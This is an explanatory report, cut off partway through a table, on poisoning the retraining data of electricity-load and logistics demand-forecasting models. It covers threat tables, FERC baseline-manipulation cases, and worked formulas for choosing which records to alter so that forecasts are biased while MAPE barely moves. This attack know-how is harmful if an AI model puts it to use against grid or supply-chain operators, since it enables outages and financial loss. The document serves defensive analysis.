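# Poisoned retraining data in energy and logistics demand forecasting: attacks, detection and defence

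## How demand-forecasting models are retrained, and what poisoning them means

Demand forecasting estimates how much of something people will use or buy at a given place and time, such as the megawatts a city will draw in each hour tomorrow, the units of a product a shop will sell next week, or the parcels that will pass through a depot. Grid operators use these forecasts to decide which power stations to start, retailers use them to order stock, and carriers use them to book drivers and vehicles. Most of the forecasts come from statistical or machine-learning models, whose parameters (the numbers that turn inputs into a forecast) are fitted to past records.

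Demand changes, so the owner of a forecasting model retrains it from time to time by refitting it on a history that includes newly recorded data. Data poisoning is the deliberate alteration of training data to make the trained model err. Someone who can falsify the records does not need access to the model, because the owner will retrain it on the falsified data.

### From meter readings to a generator schedule

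A utility that forecasts tomorrow's hourly load (the electricity trade's word for demand) starts by collecting records. *Load Forecasting* (2023), a procedure of the Australian Energy Market Operator (AEMO), lists the inputs: past metered loads, live readings from the control system, recorded and forecast temperature and humidity, wind and solar estimates, and the type of day, including school holidays and daylight saving. Some of this data comes from outside AEMO's own systems. The rooftop-solar estimates, for instance, use output readings from selected households, which AEMO obtains through PvOutput.org and Solar Analytics. The New York grid operator, NYISO, buys its hourly weather data from a vendor and fits separate models for each of eleven zones.

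The next step is to clean the data. OpenSTEF is open-source forecasting software used by the Dutch grid company Alliander at thousands of grid locations, according to LF Energy's *OpenSTEF*. It checks each series for flatlines (a meter stuck at one value) and gaps, and OpenSTEF's *Deployment* advises users to treat a burst of either alarm as a sign of trouble upstream. People also adjust records by hand. Under ISO New England's *Create Demand Forecast* (2023), the procedure for the New England grid, a forecaster updates a spreadsheet each day to "reconstitute" the actual hourly demand before work starts on the next day's forecast.

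The software then builds features, the columns of numbers that the model takes as input. Calendar features mark the hour, the weekday and holidays. Weather features hold temperature, humidity, wind or cloud. Lag features hold earlier values of the load, and OpenSTEF's *Architecture, Methodology, and Components* gives yesterday's and last week's as examples. A 14-day lag has no value for the first 14 days of the history, so OpenSTEF's *Forecasting* tells users to cut those days from training.

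Fitting means choosing the parameters that bring the model's output closest to the recorded loads. How often models are refitted varies widely. NYISO reviews and re-estimates its day-ahead models before June of each year. OpenSTEF describes daily or weekly training as typical, with a new forecast about every 15 minutes. By default, its software reuses a stored model for up to seven days. Other systems retrain in response to a trigger. In *Scalable AI for the continuous improvement of energy forecasts*, Riege, Koppenhagen and Nöbel describe a design from the German research institute Fraunhofer IEE in which a monitoring service compares past forecasts with measured values and starts retraining when forecast quality drops significantly.

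Validation comes before release and usually compares the model's forecasts with recorded demand that was not used to fit it. Riege and colleagues store every retrained model as a new version and promote it to live use only after a technical check and an expert's evaluation. OpenSTEF can compare a new model with the one it would replace, and it handicaps the old model to favour fresher ones. This preference is sensible when the main worry is that a model has gone stale, but it is less reassuring when the new data may be poisoned.

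Grid operators use the released model's forecasts to schedule generators. Chen, Tan and Zhang (2019), in *Exploiting Vulnerabilities of Load Forecasting Through Adversarial Attacks*, describe a simplified version of this process in two stages. The day before, the operator solves a "unit commitment" problem to choose which generators to switch on, given their start-up costs, their minimum running times and how fast each can change its output. On the day itself, the operator uses "economic dispatch" to divide the actual load among the running generators. If the forecast is too high, the operator pays to run generators it doesn't need. If the forecast is too low, too few generators can be running, and once the reserve runs out the operator has to cut customers off (load shedding).

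People monitor the forecasts closely. The New England forecaster publishes a first forecast by 05:30 and a second by 09:30, weights several models by their accuracy over the past seven days, and must update the forecast when actual demand differs from it by more than 400 MW and the gap looks likely to last. AEMO reviews a regional forecast when its error exceeds a threshold, from 50 MW in Tasmania to 150 MW in New South Wales, for two consecutive half-hours. Such reviews can catch a forecast that looks wrong today, but they concern the output and give the forecaster no particular reason to re-examine the months of records used to train the model.

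### The same cycle in a shop or a depot

Retailers and carriers seem to publish much less about their own procedures, so the closest account comes from research. *On the retraining frequency of global forecasting models* (Zanotti, 2025) describes refitting on each new batch of observations as common practice in retail. A weekly cycle in retail starts with sales per product and store. Analysts add prices, promotions and events, refit the model, test it on recent weeks and pass its forecasts to the people or programs that place orders. Forecasts that are too high lead to excess stock, and to waste if the goods are perishable, while forecasts that are too low lead to empty shelves and lost sales. A carrier would run much the same cycle on parcel counts per depot, using the forecasts to plan vehicles and shifts instead of stock.

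Retail forecasting involves many more series than forecasting a single regional load. Zanotti uses two public datasets, one with 30,490 daily series from ten Walmart stores and the other with weekly sales of 15,053 products from 46 mostly online retailers. With so many series, companies increasingly fit one "global" model to all of them instead of a separate model for each. All the products then share one set of parameters, so a false sales history for one product can in principle disturb the forecasts for others.

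### Training windows, residuals and MAPE

Forecasting software splits historical data into training windows, each of which pairs a stretch of the past with the stretch that followed it. Suppose daily loads from Monday to Thursday are 100, 104, 110 and 108. If the model uses two days of history to predict the next day, the first window is (100, 104) → 110 and the second is (104, 110) → 108.

Wednesday's meter reading of 110 is both the correct answer for the forecast made on Tuesday and an input to the forecast for Thursday. A load history therefore doesn't need anyone to label it. In many other uses of machine learning, the inputs and labels come from different sources, as when a person labels a picture "cat".

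Chen and colleagues write this as a formula. Let *X* at time *t* be the bundle of load, temperature and calendar values for that hour, and *L* the load. The operator chooses the parameters θ of the model *f* to solve

$$\min_{\theta}\ \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\left|f_\theta(X_{t-H},\dots,X_t)-L_{t+k}\right|$$

where *H* sets how far back the history reaches, *k* is how far ahead the forecast looks and *T* is the number of windows. The load sits inside *X* and also stands alone as the answer on the right.

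One false reading therefore enters training many times. If each window holds 168 hours of history and the 24 hours after it, and the windows advance one hour at a time, a single hourly reading serves as an input in 168 windows and as an answer in 24. Changes to inputs and answers can also cancel out. If a model forecasts each day's load as a fixed multiple of the previous day's, an attacker who scaled every past load down by a tenth would shrink the inputs and answers alike. The fitted multiple would stay the same, and the model would forecast correctly as soon as true readings returned. After the same attack, a model that forecasts from temperature alone would keep forecasting a tenth too low. The harm from falsified data therefore depends on the model's inputs as well as on how many records the attacker changes.

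Two measures of error recur in this literature. A residual is a recorded value minus the value the fitted model gives for it. If the meter recorded 105 MW and the model gives 100 MW, the residual is +5 MW. MAPE, the mean absolute percentage error, is the average size of the forecast errors, each taken as a percentage of actual demand. Forecasts of 110 and 190 MW against actual loads of 100 and 200 MW are off by 10% and 5%, so the MAPE is 7.5%. In practice, actual demand means recorded demand, so if the records are false, a low MAPE may show only that the forecasts match them.

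### The error that outlasts the false data

Poisoning corrupts the records a model is trained on, so its forecasts can be wrong even when its live inputs are accurate. Suppose a utility fits a straight line to two records, 90 MW at 20 °C and 110 MW at 30 °C, so its forecast rises by 2 MW per degree. An attacker lowers the second record by a tenth, to 99 MW, and the refitted line rises by only 0.9 MW per degree. On the next 30 °C day, every thermometer and meter reads correctly, but the model forecasts 99 MW and demand is 110 MW. At 35 °C, it forecasts 103.5 MW and demand is 120 MW. The error remains until someone refits the model on correct records, even if the attacker left long ago.

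To tell the two kinds of attack apart, one can check the forecasts after the falsification stops and the model receives only true inputs. If they recover without a refit, the attack worked at forecast time. If they stay wrong, the false data has reached the parameters. In *Data Poisoning*, a review of attacks on machine learning in power grids, Agah, Mohammadi and colleagues (2024) make the same distinction, based on whether the attacker alters the data before training or while the model is in use. They call the second kind evasion, a common name for a forecast-time attack. They found far more work on evasion than on poisoning, which they attribute to an assumption that training is secure.

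Chen and colleagues state that assumption. They write that an attacker who wants a wrong forecast can alter either the inputs or the model's parameters, and they choose the inputs because the trained model is "often safely kept by the operators" while the weather forecast comes from an outside service. They trained three kinds of neural network on hourly Swiss load data from 2015 to 2017, then altered only the temperatures fed to the trained networks. They chose the alterations in two ways. In one, the attacker trains a surrogate for the victim's model and uses it to find which small temperature changes move the forecast most. In the other, the attacker repeatedly queries the real model with slightly different temperatures and observes how the forecast changes. Neither method requires knowledge of the model's parameters.

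Changing temperatures by no more than 4 °F raised the MAPE from 1.5–1.7% to 9–13%. The researchers then used forecasts that the attack had lowered to run a simplified Swiss power system with seven generators. Over ten weeks, the surrogate method led to load shedding on 27% of days and the query method on 31%, and on most days the scheduled generators could not follow the steepest changes in load. These figures probably overstate the surrogate method's effectiveness, because the attacker's surrogate model learned from exactly the same data as the victim's model. The researchers concede that a smaller or different dataset could weaken it. Chen, Tan and colleagues (2019), in *Vulnerabilities of Power System Operations to Load Forecasting Data Injection Attacks*, later applied the query method to two standard test networks, again with the trained model out of the attacker's reach.

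By the test above, this is a forecast-time attack, and Agah and colleagues classify it as one. The model regains its original accuracy once the true weather feed returns. This holds because Chen and colleagues train on recorded weather and use forecast weather only in operation, so the falsified feed never enters the training history. If an operator archived the incoming weather forecasts and trained the next model on them, the same falsification would become poisoning.

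The second case has the opposite label. In *Data Poisoning Attacks against Autoregressive Models*, Alfeld, Zhu and Barford (2016) study a forecaster who predicts each value of a series as a weighted sum of the values just before it. In their running example, the weights are 0.5 on the latest day and −0.6 on the day before. If Monday's value is 1 and Tuesday's is 2, the forecast for Wednesday is 0.5 × 2 − 0.6 × 1 = 0.4. The forecaster then uses that forecast as an input to predict −1 for Thursday, and repeats the step to predict −0.74 for Friday. The attacker can misreport the values for Monday and Tuesday. If the attacker reports Tuesday's value as 3 instead of 2, the same weights give forecasts of 0.9, −1.35 and about −1.22.

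Alfeld and colleagues give a method for calculating the best such misreport. The attacker chooses a target series, and the method finds the changes that bring the forecasts closest to it, with either a limit on how much the attacker can alter or a penalty for each alteration. In a test on 2014 US natural gas prices, they fitted a model that forecasts from the previous five days' prices and let two attackers add small amounts to those prices. One wanted two spikes in the next ten days of forecasts and came very close to the best result the model allowed. The other wanted two dips and largely missed the first.

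The weights stay fixed throughout. The researchers describe the victim as a "fixed (presumably learned)" model and compare their attacker's motive with that of a spammer who rewords a message to get past an existing filter, a standard example of evasion. So despite the paper's title, this is also a forecast-time attack. The forecasts in the example are right again after two days of honest values. Fixed weights also limit which forecasts the attacker can produce. No misreport can produce forecasts of 1, 10 and 10 for the three days, because with Wednesday at 1 and Thursday at 10 the model must give 4.4 for Friday. An attacker who poisons the training data does not face that limit, because the weights can change.

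The gas example also shows why the test can be applied only after the false values have dropped out of the model's inputs. A model with lag features keeps using a false reading for as long as the lag reaches back, up to two weeks with a 14-day lag, even without retraining. In a system that retrains weekly, a reading falsified today may do both kinds of harm, first as an input to tomorrow's forecast and then as training data at the weekend.

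### Grid monitoring, broken sensors and real change

False data injection is an older concern among power engineers than poisoning. In its classic form, an attacker falsifies the measurements that a grid operator uses to estimate the network's current state, such as its voltages, in a way that evades the standard check for bad data. The operator's estimate is wrong until the next set of accurate measurements arrives. Agah and colleagues found that the literatures on the two attacks overlap and that "poisoning" is the term more specific to machine learning. The attacks can also overlap in practice, because measurements falsified to deceive a control room may be archived and later used to train a load-forecasting model.

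Ordinary sensor faults are harder to distinguish from poisoning because their effects can last just as long. If a meter sticks for a month and data cleaning misses it, the bad readings will affect the next model as durably as an attacker's changes would. The difference is intent, which matters for detection. A flatline check finds a stuck meter because it repeats one value, but an attacker can choose changes that vary like real demand and stay within the range the check allows.

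In drift, the records are accurate but demand itself has changed. Riege and colleagues distinguish a change in a model's inputs from a change in the relation between those inputs and the quantity being forecast, and give heat pump installation as an example of changing consumption. Retraining is the normal remedy for drift, but it also lets poisoned data into the model. Drift and poisoning can look alike to forecasters, since both can make residuals grow in one direction over several weeks. A monitoring service that starts retraining whenever forecasts and measurements diverge will also do so when the measurements have been falsified, and the new model will learn from the false data.

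One of Alfeld and colleagues' examples falls between these categories. A paper mill turns on heaters to raise its electricity use and mislead whoever is forecasting it. The meter accurately records real consumption, so no check on the integrity of the records would find anything wrong.

Attackers may poison training data for different purposes. General poisoning is meant to raise or bias forecast errors under all conditions. Targeted poisoning is meant to change the forecast for chosen conditions, such as hot weekday afternoons, while other forecasts stay accurate. With a backdoor, the model learns to give the attacker's chosen forecast when a particular pattern, the trigger, appears in its input. General poisoning should be visible in the MAPE, provided someone computes it against true demand. Targeted poisoning and backdoors may barely change it. A 20% error in 20 hours of the year adds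 less than 0.05 percentage points to the annual figure, though those may be the hours when the grid has the least spare capacity.

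## Working out who could alter the data and what they would gain

A threat model is a written account of who could attack a system, how they would get in and what they would gain. The easiest way to write one for a retraining process is to list every data series that reaches the training history and make notes on each. The notes cover who can change the series, how much of the history that person could change, whether the owner could later restore the true values, and who would profit from a wrong forecast.

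A secure training server gives limited protection against poisoning because most of the data comes from somewhere else. Owners may still want to skip this analysis because they assume that training on their own servers is safe. Agah and colleagues blame the same assumption for the shortage of poisoning research. Their review discusses only two poisoning studies on load forecasting. One altered load and temperature records, and the other concerned federated learning, in which sites train a model jointly by sending parameters instead of data to a server. They also found that poisoning papers propose new defences less often than papers on forecast-time attacks do.

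### Access to each kind of record

Customers have physical access to their meters and have long tampered with them to cut their bills. One customer controls one meter's readings, whereas an intruder in the system that collects the readings could change thousands of them. Agah and colleagues describe research in which computer-generated readings of low usage got past electricity-theft detectors. If a utility builds a neighbourhood forecast from such readings, the forecast will be too low, even though the thief may have no interest in forecasts.

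Once the readings are in a database, anyone with write access can change them, including an administrator, a contractor or an intruder with a stolen password. They can also change any past reading, which someone tampering with a meter cannot do. Some staff, like New England's forecasters, alter records as part of their job. Stored readings are fairly easy to restore if the utility keeps an untouched copy where the intruder can't reach it.

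A single supplier often provides a whole column of weather data in the training table. Agah and colleagues call the weather feed an easy access point for an attacker at forecast time, and an attacker can also use it to alter the training data if the owner archives the feed for training. Other outside feeds have many small suppliers, such as the households whose solar readings contribute to AEMO's estimates. An owner can usually replace false temperatures later with records from a public weather service, but has no such second source for household solar output.

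Customers enter sales orders and bookings themselves, so anyone with an account can add to a distributor's history. Whether a fake order stays there depends on how the training table defines demand. If the table counts orders on the day customers place them and never subtracts cancellations, the fake order stays permanently. Counting only deliveries removes it, but also leaves out real demand that the distributor couldn't fill.

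Carriers use vehicle and vessel positions to help predict when work will reach a depot or port. A driver can falsify this data by leaving a tracking device in a parked van. Ships broadcast their identity and position by radio through the Automatic Identification System, whose standard messages carry no proof of who sent them. A crew can therefore report a false position, and someone ashore with a transmitter can invent a ship. The owner may be able to correct false tracks afterwards using gate logs and port records.

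### False records and staged behaviour

A false record contains a value that doesn't match what happened. In staged behaviour, the record is accurate, but someone made the event happen so that it would be recorded. In an example from Alfeld and colleagues, a paper mill stages behaviour by turning on heaters to mislead a forecaster. A program that books 300 delivery slots and cancels them the evening before is also staging behaviour.

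In 2020, the Berlin artist Simon Weckert pulled a handcart containing 99 phones along a street as an art project, and Google Maps showed a traffic jam there. The phones really were moving slowly along the street, but the software treated them as cars. The project shows that an outsider could alter a live map through the data phones send, but it does not show an effect on a retrained model.

Staged records pass any integrity check and have no original value to restore. The owner has to estimate what the customer would have done otherwise, which is itself a forecasting problem.

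Staging demand requires no break-in, but it usually costs money, so the people most likely to do it are those with a financial interest in the result. Hijacking appliances would remove that limit, because other people would pay for the electricity. Madabhushi and Dewri, in *Mitigating Over-Generalization in Anomalous Power Consumption Detection using Adversarial Training*, assume an attacker who knows nothing about the utility's model but takes over smart thermostats, water heaters and electric vehicles and switches them on together. At their figure of 4.5 kW per water heater, 10,000 heating at once would add 45 MW. However, the study tests detectors of unusual household consumption and does not examine how retraining on the surge would affect a forecasting model.

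### Inflated baselines in New England and Indiana

The best-documented precedents for staging come from demand response, in which a grid operator pays large customers to use less electricity when demand is high. To work out the payment, the operator estimates how much the customer would otherwise have used. This estimate, called the baseline, is a very simple demand forecast that averages the customer's recent load. The operator recalculates it as new readings arrive.

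*Order Approving Stipulation and Consent Agreement* (2016), a settlement between the US Federal Energy Regulatory Commission and Lincoln Paper and Tissue, sets out how ISO New England calculated baselines in 2007. A customer's first baseline was its average load between 7 a.m. and 6 p.m. on five business days. Each later day's load then adjusted the baseline, except on days when ISO New England had accepted the customer's offer to cut consumption. Excluding those days made sense because load would be unusually low. A customer with a baseline of 19 MW that drew 16 MW from the grid was paid for 3 MW.

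On each of the five baseline days, Lincoln turned down the generator at its Maine mill by 3 MW from shortly before 7 a.m. until just after 6 p.m., and bought the missing power from the grid for about $10,000 in all. It then offered to cut its load on almost every working day, nearly always at the minimum price of $50 per MWh, and ISO New England accepted nearly every offer. Each accepted offer kept another normal day out of the baseline average, which started at 19.39 MW and was still 17.73 MW six months later. Lincoln received $379,016 for reductions that FERC found it never made.

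Rumford Paper, also in Maine, did the same on a larger scale. According to FERC's *Order Approving Stipulation and Consent Agreement* (2013), the company cut its own generation by 30–40 MW during the baseline days, which cost it $120,000, and received $2.84 million. Rumford's senior managers repeatedly asked whether the plan was legitimate, and the consultant who had proposed it told them it was. FERC (2013) issued separate penalty orders against that consultant, Richard Silkman, and his firm, Competitive Energy Services. They settled in November 2020. FERC lists penalties of $600,000 for Silkman and $708,159 for the firm, which also gave up $166,841.

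FERC's *Order Approving Stipulation and Consent Agreement* (2024) describes how Linde, an industrial gas company, went further in Indiana by consuming power it had no use for. The regional operator, MISO, looked back 45 days to calculate a baseline and normally left out days with accepted offers. Linde worked out that seven days of high consumption would set its baseline for the next 38. From 2020 it ran some equipment solely to raise its electricity use and vented the resulting gases into the air. It earned about $48.5 million in net revenue from the programme between August 2017 and July 2022.

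All three companies agreed to the facts in these settlements but neither admitted nor denied breaking the rules. Lincoln had earlier denied creating a misleading baseline on purpose. FERC's enforcement staff concluded that Linde had failed to reduce its load when MISO accepted its offers, which is a narrower allegation than inflating a baseline.

The cases show that customers will stage real consumption to change an estimate of their demand, and that a few days of staging can distort the estimate for months. A rule for cleaning data can also keep false data from being corrected. Both operators excluded days they had good reason to think unrepresentative, but the readings from those days would have corrected the baseline. A forecaster who drops event days, outages or promotions from the training history could have the same problem.

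The cases don't show that anyone corrupted a grid operator's load forecast. A baseline covers one customer and is used to calculate a payment, not to schedule generators. A New England forecaster must now consider an update when the gap reaches 400 MW. Rumford's 30–40 MW is about a tenth of that, so it would have been hard to see in a regional forecast, but it could have badly distorted a forecast for the local substation.

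Nobody appears to have publicly confirmed a case of an attacker poisoning a demand forecaster through retraining, in electricity or in logistics. IMPO's *How Bad Data from Cyberattacks Destroys Supply Chains*, an opinion piece in a trade magazine, warns that corrupted records can keep influencing decisions long after a company has contained a breach, but it gives no example. The lack of cases is only weak evidence of safety, because a company would have to suspect its historical training data before it could confirm an attack, and it could easily mistake the resulting errors for drift.

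### Warnings about intrusions in late 2026

Putting false records in a company's database requires an insider or a break-in, and US authorities were warning of break-ins in late 2026. The warning closest to logistics data came on 5 November and described an "ongoing cyber threat" to industrial refrigeration (Claims Journal, 2026, *US Warns of 'Ongoing Cyber Threat' to Industrial Refrigeration Systems*). The FBI and other agencies said the activity also targeted cold-chain monitoring systems, which track the temperature of chilled goods in storage and transit (Ohlemeier, 2026, *Industrial Refrigeration and Cold Chain Monitoring Systems Under Attack, FBI Warns*). In September, the FBI and the Coast Guard were investigating suspected cyberattacks on ships entering US waters (Jones, 2026, *FBI, Coast Guard probe suspected cyberattacks on ships entering US waters*).

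On 5 December the FBI warned that attackers had been using AI against several critical infrastructure sectors since at least October. The statement quoted in *FBI issues new warning over AI cyberattacks targeting U.S. government* (Skinner, 2026) gives government and law enforcement as examples, not energy or freight. Earlier that week, the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) said it had responded to "numerous" attacks involving automated AI tools, some on infrastructure organisations.

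The reports on energy are more specific but rely on different kinds of sources. *Iran-linked hackers renew targeting of water, energy utilities* (Geller, 2026) reports that security researchers found an Iran-linked group targeting water and energy utilities again. *Federal authorities disrupt China-backed hacking operation targeting US critical infrastructure* (Jones, 2026) draws on court records of a years-long campaign whose targets included the Department of Energy and power companies.

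These reports are evidence about access. An intruder who can read a load history can also copy it to plan an attack, but would still have to alter it without being noticed. Some organisations would probably not notice the alteration either. Paganini (2026) reported in *CISA Red Team Fully Compromised Two Critical Infrastructure Orgs* that CISA's test teams had fully compromised two infrastructure organisations. One isolated the affected machines within minutes, and the other never detected the breach.

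### What the attacker knows and how much they can change

An attacker with full knowledge knows the training data, the model type, its features and the retraining schedule. Agah and colleagues call an attack "white box" when the attacker knows the original dataset and "black box" when the attacker has to estimate it. Most real attackers probably fall somewhere in between. Grid operators publish a good deal about their inputs, timing and review thresholds, so an outsider can have partial knowledge without breaking in. Linde knew everything it needed because MISO published the baseline method in its tariff.

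An attacker with partial knowledge can train a surrogate model on similar data and design the alterations against it. This is harder for poisoning than for a forecast-time attack, because the surrogate must imitate how the victim cleans the data and refits the model, as well as how the finished model responds to an input. Trial and error is also slower than with a live model, where a query shows the effect at once, because a poisoner has to wait for the next retraining, which may be a week or a year away.

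The attacker's budget has two parts, the share of records altered and the size of each alteration. Agah and colleagues write the attacker's problem as

$$\max_{\delta}\ L(\theta,\ x+\delta,\ y)$$

where δ is the alteration, *L* the model's error, θ its parameters, *x* its input and *y* the correct output. This describes a forecast-time attack well, since θ stays fixed. In poisoning, the owner fits θ to an altered history *D* + δ and then uses the model on true inputs, so the problem becomes

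$$\max_{\delta}\ L\big(\theta(D+\delta),\ x,\ y\big)$$

with at most a share ε of the records altered, each by no more than a size *s*.

Suppose ε is 5% and *s* is 20%. In a year of hourly data, the attacker can lower 438 of the 8,760 readings by 20%. If the attacker picks those readings at random, the average recorded load falls by about 1%. If the attacker picks the 438 hottest hours, every load reading from that year's hottest weather is 20% too low, and the model has little other data on such hours. *Manipulating Supply Chain Demand Forecasting With Targeted Poisoning Attacks* examines an attacker with this sort of aim, who controls a linear regression model's forecast of customer demand for one chosen case without spoiling its overall accuracy.

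An attacker's access determines how many records they can change and by how much. A weather vendor can alter every temperature, but only slightly, because larger changes would lead someone to compare the data with another source. An intruder in the database can alter any share of the records, but data checks limit the size of each change. That share should be measured against the records the calculation actually uses. Linde's seven days were less than a sixth of MISO's 45-day period, but they could set the whole baseline because the other days were excluded.

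### From a wrong forecast to a cost

How much an attacker gains or destroys depends on whether the forecast is too low or too high. Suppose true demand is 1,000 units, each missing unit costs 8 and each surplus unit costs 2. A forecast 15% too low leaves the planner 150 units short, at a cost of 1,200. A forecast 15% too high leaves 150 surplus units, at a cost of 300. MAPE is the same for both forecasts, although the first error costs four times as much.

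Planners who know these costs order more than the forecast. A missing unit costs four times as much as a surplus one, so it pays to order enough to cover demand 80% of the time. If demand follows a bell curve around the forecast with a standard deviation of 100 units, this means ordering 84 units above the forecast. The low forecast then leads to an order of 934 and a cost of 528, and the high one to an order of 1,234 and a cost of 468. With an accurate forecast, the cost would have been 168.

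The margin removes most of the difference, but it is also calculated from past demand. An attacker who makes past demand look half as variable would halve the margin to 42 units, and the low forecast would then cost 864. A threat model should therefore cover any data used to set reserves or safety stock, as well as the data used to make the forecast.

In generator scheduling, the harm from a forecast error rises in steps. Suppose a utility with a true peak of 1,000 MW schedules enough generators to cover its forecast plus 100 MW of reserve. If the forecast is 5% low, it has 1,050 MW available and nobody loses power, but half the reserve is gone and the failure of one large generator could cause a shortage. If the forecast is 15% low, only 950 MW is available, and the operator has to find 50 MW from fast-starting plants or neighbouring grids, or cut customers off. If the forecast is 15% high,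 the utility pays for 150 MW of capacity it doesn't need or, as Agah and colleagues note, draws on stored energy unnecessarily.

Fleet capacity also changes in steps, one van at a time. If a van holds 120 parcels, a depot expecting 1,000 parcels books nine vans. A forecast of either 850 or 960 leads it to book eight, which leaves 40 parcels behind. An attacker who knows the van size can therefore do as much damage with a 4% error as with a 15% one, and the smaller error is much less likely to attract attention.

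An attack that lowers a retailer's forecasts can keep them low after the attacker has left, because a shop cannot sell more than it has in stock. If a low forecast leads a shop to order 850 units and customers want 1,000, the till records 850 sales. The forecast then looks accurate, and the next retraining uses the low sales figure, even if every new record is genuine. To recover, the retailer needs some record of unmet demand, such as the hours a product was out of stock. Electricity forecasting mostly avoids this problem because meters record all the load unless the operator has cut customers off, and a parcel depot still counts parcels that go out late.

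### A threat table for a utility and a distributor

The two companies below are invented. The utility has a peak load of 1,000 MW and retrains its forecasting model each week on three years of hourly data. Its stored load history deserves attention first, because one person with write access could change any part of it, and the changes could lead to both outages and trading profits.

| Utility's data source | Who could change it | How much | Can the utility restore the truth? | Who would gain, and how |
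|---|---|---|---|---|
| Customer meters | A customer, or an intruder in the collection system | One channel, or all of them | Partly, by comparing totals with substation meters | A customer who wants a lower bill |
| Stored load history | An administrator, contractor or intruder | Any hour in three years | Yes, from a separate copy of the original readings | A generator owner who sells at short notice when forecasts are low, or a hostile state seeking outages |
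| Weather history | The vendor, or an intruder in its feed | The whole temperature column, by a degree or two | Yes, from public weather records | The same parties as for the load history |
| A factory's real consumption | A factory with its own generator | 40 MW, or 4% of peak, on days it chooses | No, only estimate normal use | The factory, through demand-response payments |
| Household appliances | Someone who has hijacked 10,000 water heaters | About 45 MW for short periods | No, only estimate normal use | An extortionist or a hostile state |

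The distributor delivers chilled food from three depots to 400 shops and retrains its forecasting model each week on two years of daily orders. The shops' own orders are the first data to examine, because altering them takes no technical skill and a manager may do it for ordinary commercial reasons without meaning to harm the forecast.

| Distributor's data source | Who could change it | How much | Can the distributor restore the truth? | Who would gain, and how |
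|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shop orders | A shop manager, or someone with a stolen login | One shop's orders, or many with more logins | Mostly, by subtracting cancellations and returns | A manager securing scarce stock, or a rival who wants the distributor to waste food |
| Order database | An administrator, contractor or intruder | Any product on any day | Yes, from invoices and delivery notes | An extortionist, or a supplier who wants larger orders |
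| Promotion calendar | Sales staff or a supplier | Every product on promotion | Yes, from published prices | A supplier whose product gets more stock |
| Van positions | A driver, or the tracking company | One van, or the whole fleet | Partly, from depot gate logs | A driver who wants a lighter round |
| Cold-store temperatures | Site staff or an intruder | All records from one depot | Only if a separate thermometer kept a log | Staff hiding spoilage, or an extortionist |

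## Altering past records to bias or degrade the next model

An attacker who can edit a load history must choose which records to change and by how much. The simplest method is to pick records at random and raise or lower them all, which requires no knowledge of the forecasting model. An attacker who knows the model's inputs can do more damage with fewer changes by altering the records that a particular forecast depends on. Researchers have also written programs that search for the most damaging alteration.

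### Raising or lowering records in bulk

Song and Wang (2025), in *A Self-scaled Approximate ℓ0 Regularization Robust Model for Outlier Detection*, simulate bulk alteration in the usual way for load-forecasting research. They take two years of hourly New England loads, pick a random share of them (up to 80%) and raise each one by a random percentage. They then fit a model to the altered history and compare its forecasts with the true loads of the following year. Raising the records imitates an attacker who wants the utility to waste money. In other runs, they lower the records to imitate an attacker who wants a blackout. *Benchmarking Robustness of Load Forecasting Models under Data Integrity Attacks* (2017) compares four older models under data integrity attacks.

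The model that Song and Wang attack is a linear regression that load forecasters often use as a benchmark:

$$y_t=\beta_0+\beta_1\,\text{Trend}_t+\beta_2H_t+\beta_3W_t+\beta_4M_t+\beta_5H_tW_t+f(T_t)$$

Here *y* is the load, and *H*, *W* and *M* mark the hour, the weekday and the month. The last term, *f*(*T*), contains the temperature, its square and its cube, whose effects can differ by hour and by month. Written out in full, the model has 285 input columns. Least squares finds the coefficients β that minimize the sum of squared residuals.

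A least-squares forecast is a weighted sum of all the recorded loads. The weights depend on the temperatures and the calendar but not on the loads themselves, so the effect of bulk alteration is easy to predict. If an attacker raises a random share *k* of the records by an average fraction *m*, the recorded loads rise by a factor of 1 + *km* on average, and so do the forecasts:

$$\text{new forecast}\approx(1+k\,m)\times\text{old forecast}$$

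Raising 30% of the records by 20% raises the forecasts by about 6%, so the model forecasts 1,060 MW for a peak of 1,000 MW. Raising 60% of the records by 10% has the same effect. Because the attacker picks records at random, the increase in individual forecasts scatters around 6%. With two years of hourly data and 285 columns, the scatter is roughly calculated to be a little over one percentage point under ordinary conditions.

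The rule holds for models that use past loads only as training targets. In a model with lag features, the altered loads are also inputs. Random alterations make yesterday's load a less reliable predictor of today's, so the fitted model gives it less weight, and the shift in the forecasts can differ from *k* times *m*.

A small bias of this kind barely changes the MAPE. Without an attack, the benchmark's MAPE averages about 4.1% over Song and Wang's ten New England series. If the errors follow a bell curve, a 1% bias (10% of the records raised by 10%) increases it only to about 4.2%, and a 6% bias to about 6.6%. The average signed error, in which high and low forecasts cancel out, would show either bias directly if someone calculated it against true demand.

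Attackers can also alter a continuous stretch of readings. *Cyber-resilient machine learning framework for accurate individual load forecasting and anomaly detection* (2025), a study of household meter data, lists scaling, ramping and random changes as the three most common attacks on load records. Scaling multiplies the readings by a constant, and ramping changes them by an amount that grows over time. The *k* times *m* rule can badly understate the harm from altering a single stretch. Suppose an attacker raises every reading in one of the two Julys by 20%. That is about 4% of the records, so the rule gives a shift of less than 1%. But the benchmark estimates its July coefficients from those two months alone, so its July forecasts rise by roughly 10% while its other forecasts hardly change.

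### Choosing which records to alter

The weights in a least-squares forecast show which records an attacker would want to change. If the attacker changes the load in record *i* by Δ*y*, the forecast for conditions *x*₀ moves by

$$\Delta\hat y(x_0)=x_0^{\top}(X^{\top}X)^{-1}x_i\;\Delta y_i$$

where *X* is the table of inputs with one row per record, and *x*ᵢ is the row for the altered record. The part in front of Δ*y* is the record's weight. For a model that fits a straight line to temperature, the weight is

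$$\frac1n+\frac{(T_0-\bar T)(T_i-\bar T)}{\sum_j (T_j-\bar T)^2}$$

where *n* is the number of records, *T*₀ the temperature of the forecast day, *T*ᵢ that of the altered day and *T̄* the average. Every record gets the same 1/*n*. The rest of the weight is large when the altered day and the forecast day are both far from the average temperature, and it is negative when they lie on opposite sides of it.

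Suppose a utility has five records, with loads of 100, 105, 110, 115 and 120 at 10, 15, 20, 25 and 30 °C. The fitted line rises by 1 per degree, so the forecast is 110 at 20 °C and 125 at 35 °C. An attacker adds 10 to the load recorded at 30 °C and subtracts 10 from the load recorded at 10 °C.

| Temperature | True load | Load in the altered history | Weight in the 20 °C forecast | Weight in the 35 °C forecast | Value on the new line | Residual |
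|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 °C | 100 | 90 | 0.2 | −0.4 | 92 | −2 |
| 15 °C | 105 | 105 | 0.2 | −0.1 | 101 | +4 |
| 20 °C | 110 | 110 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 110 | 0 |
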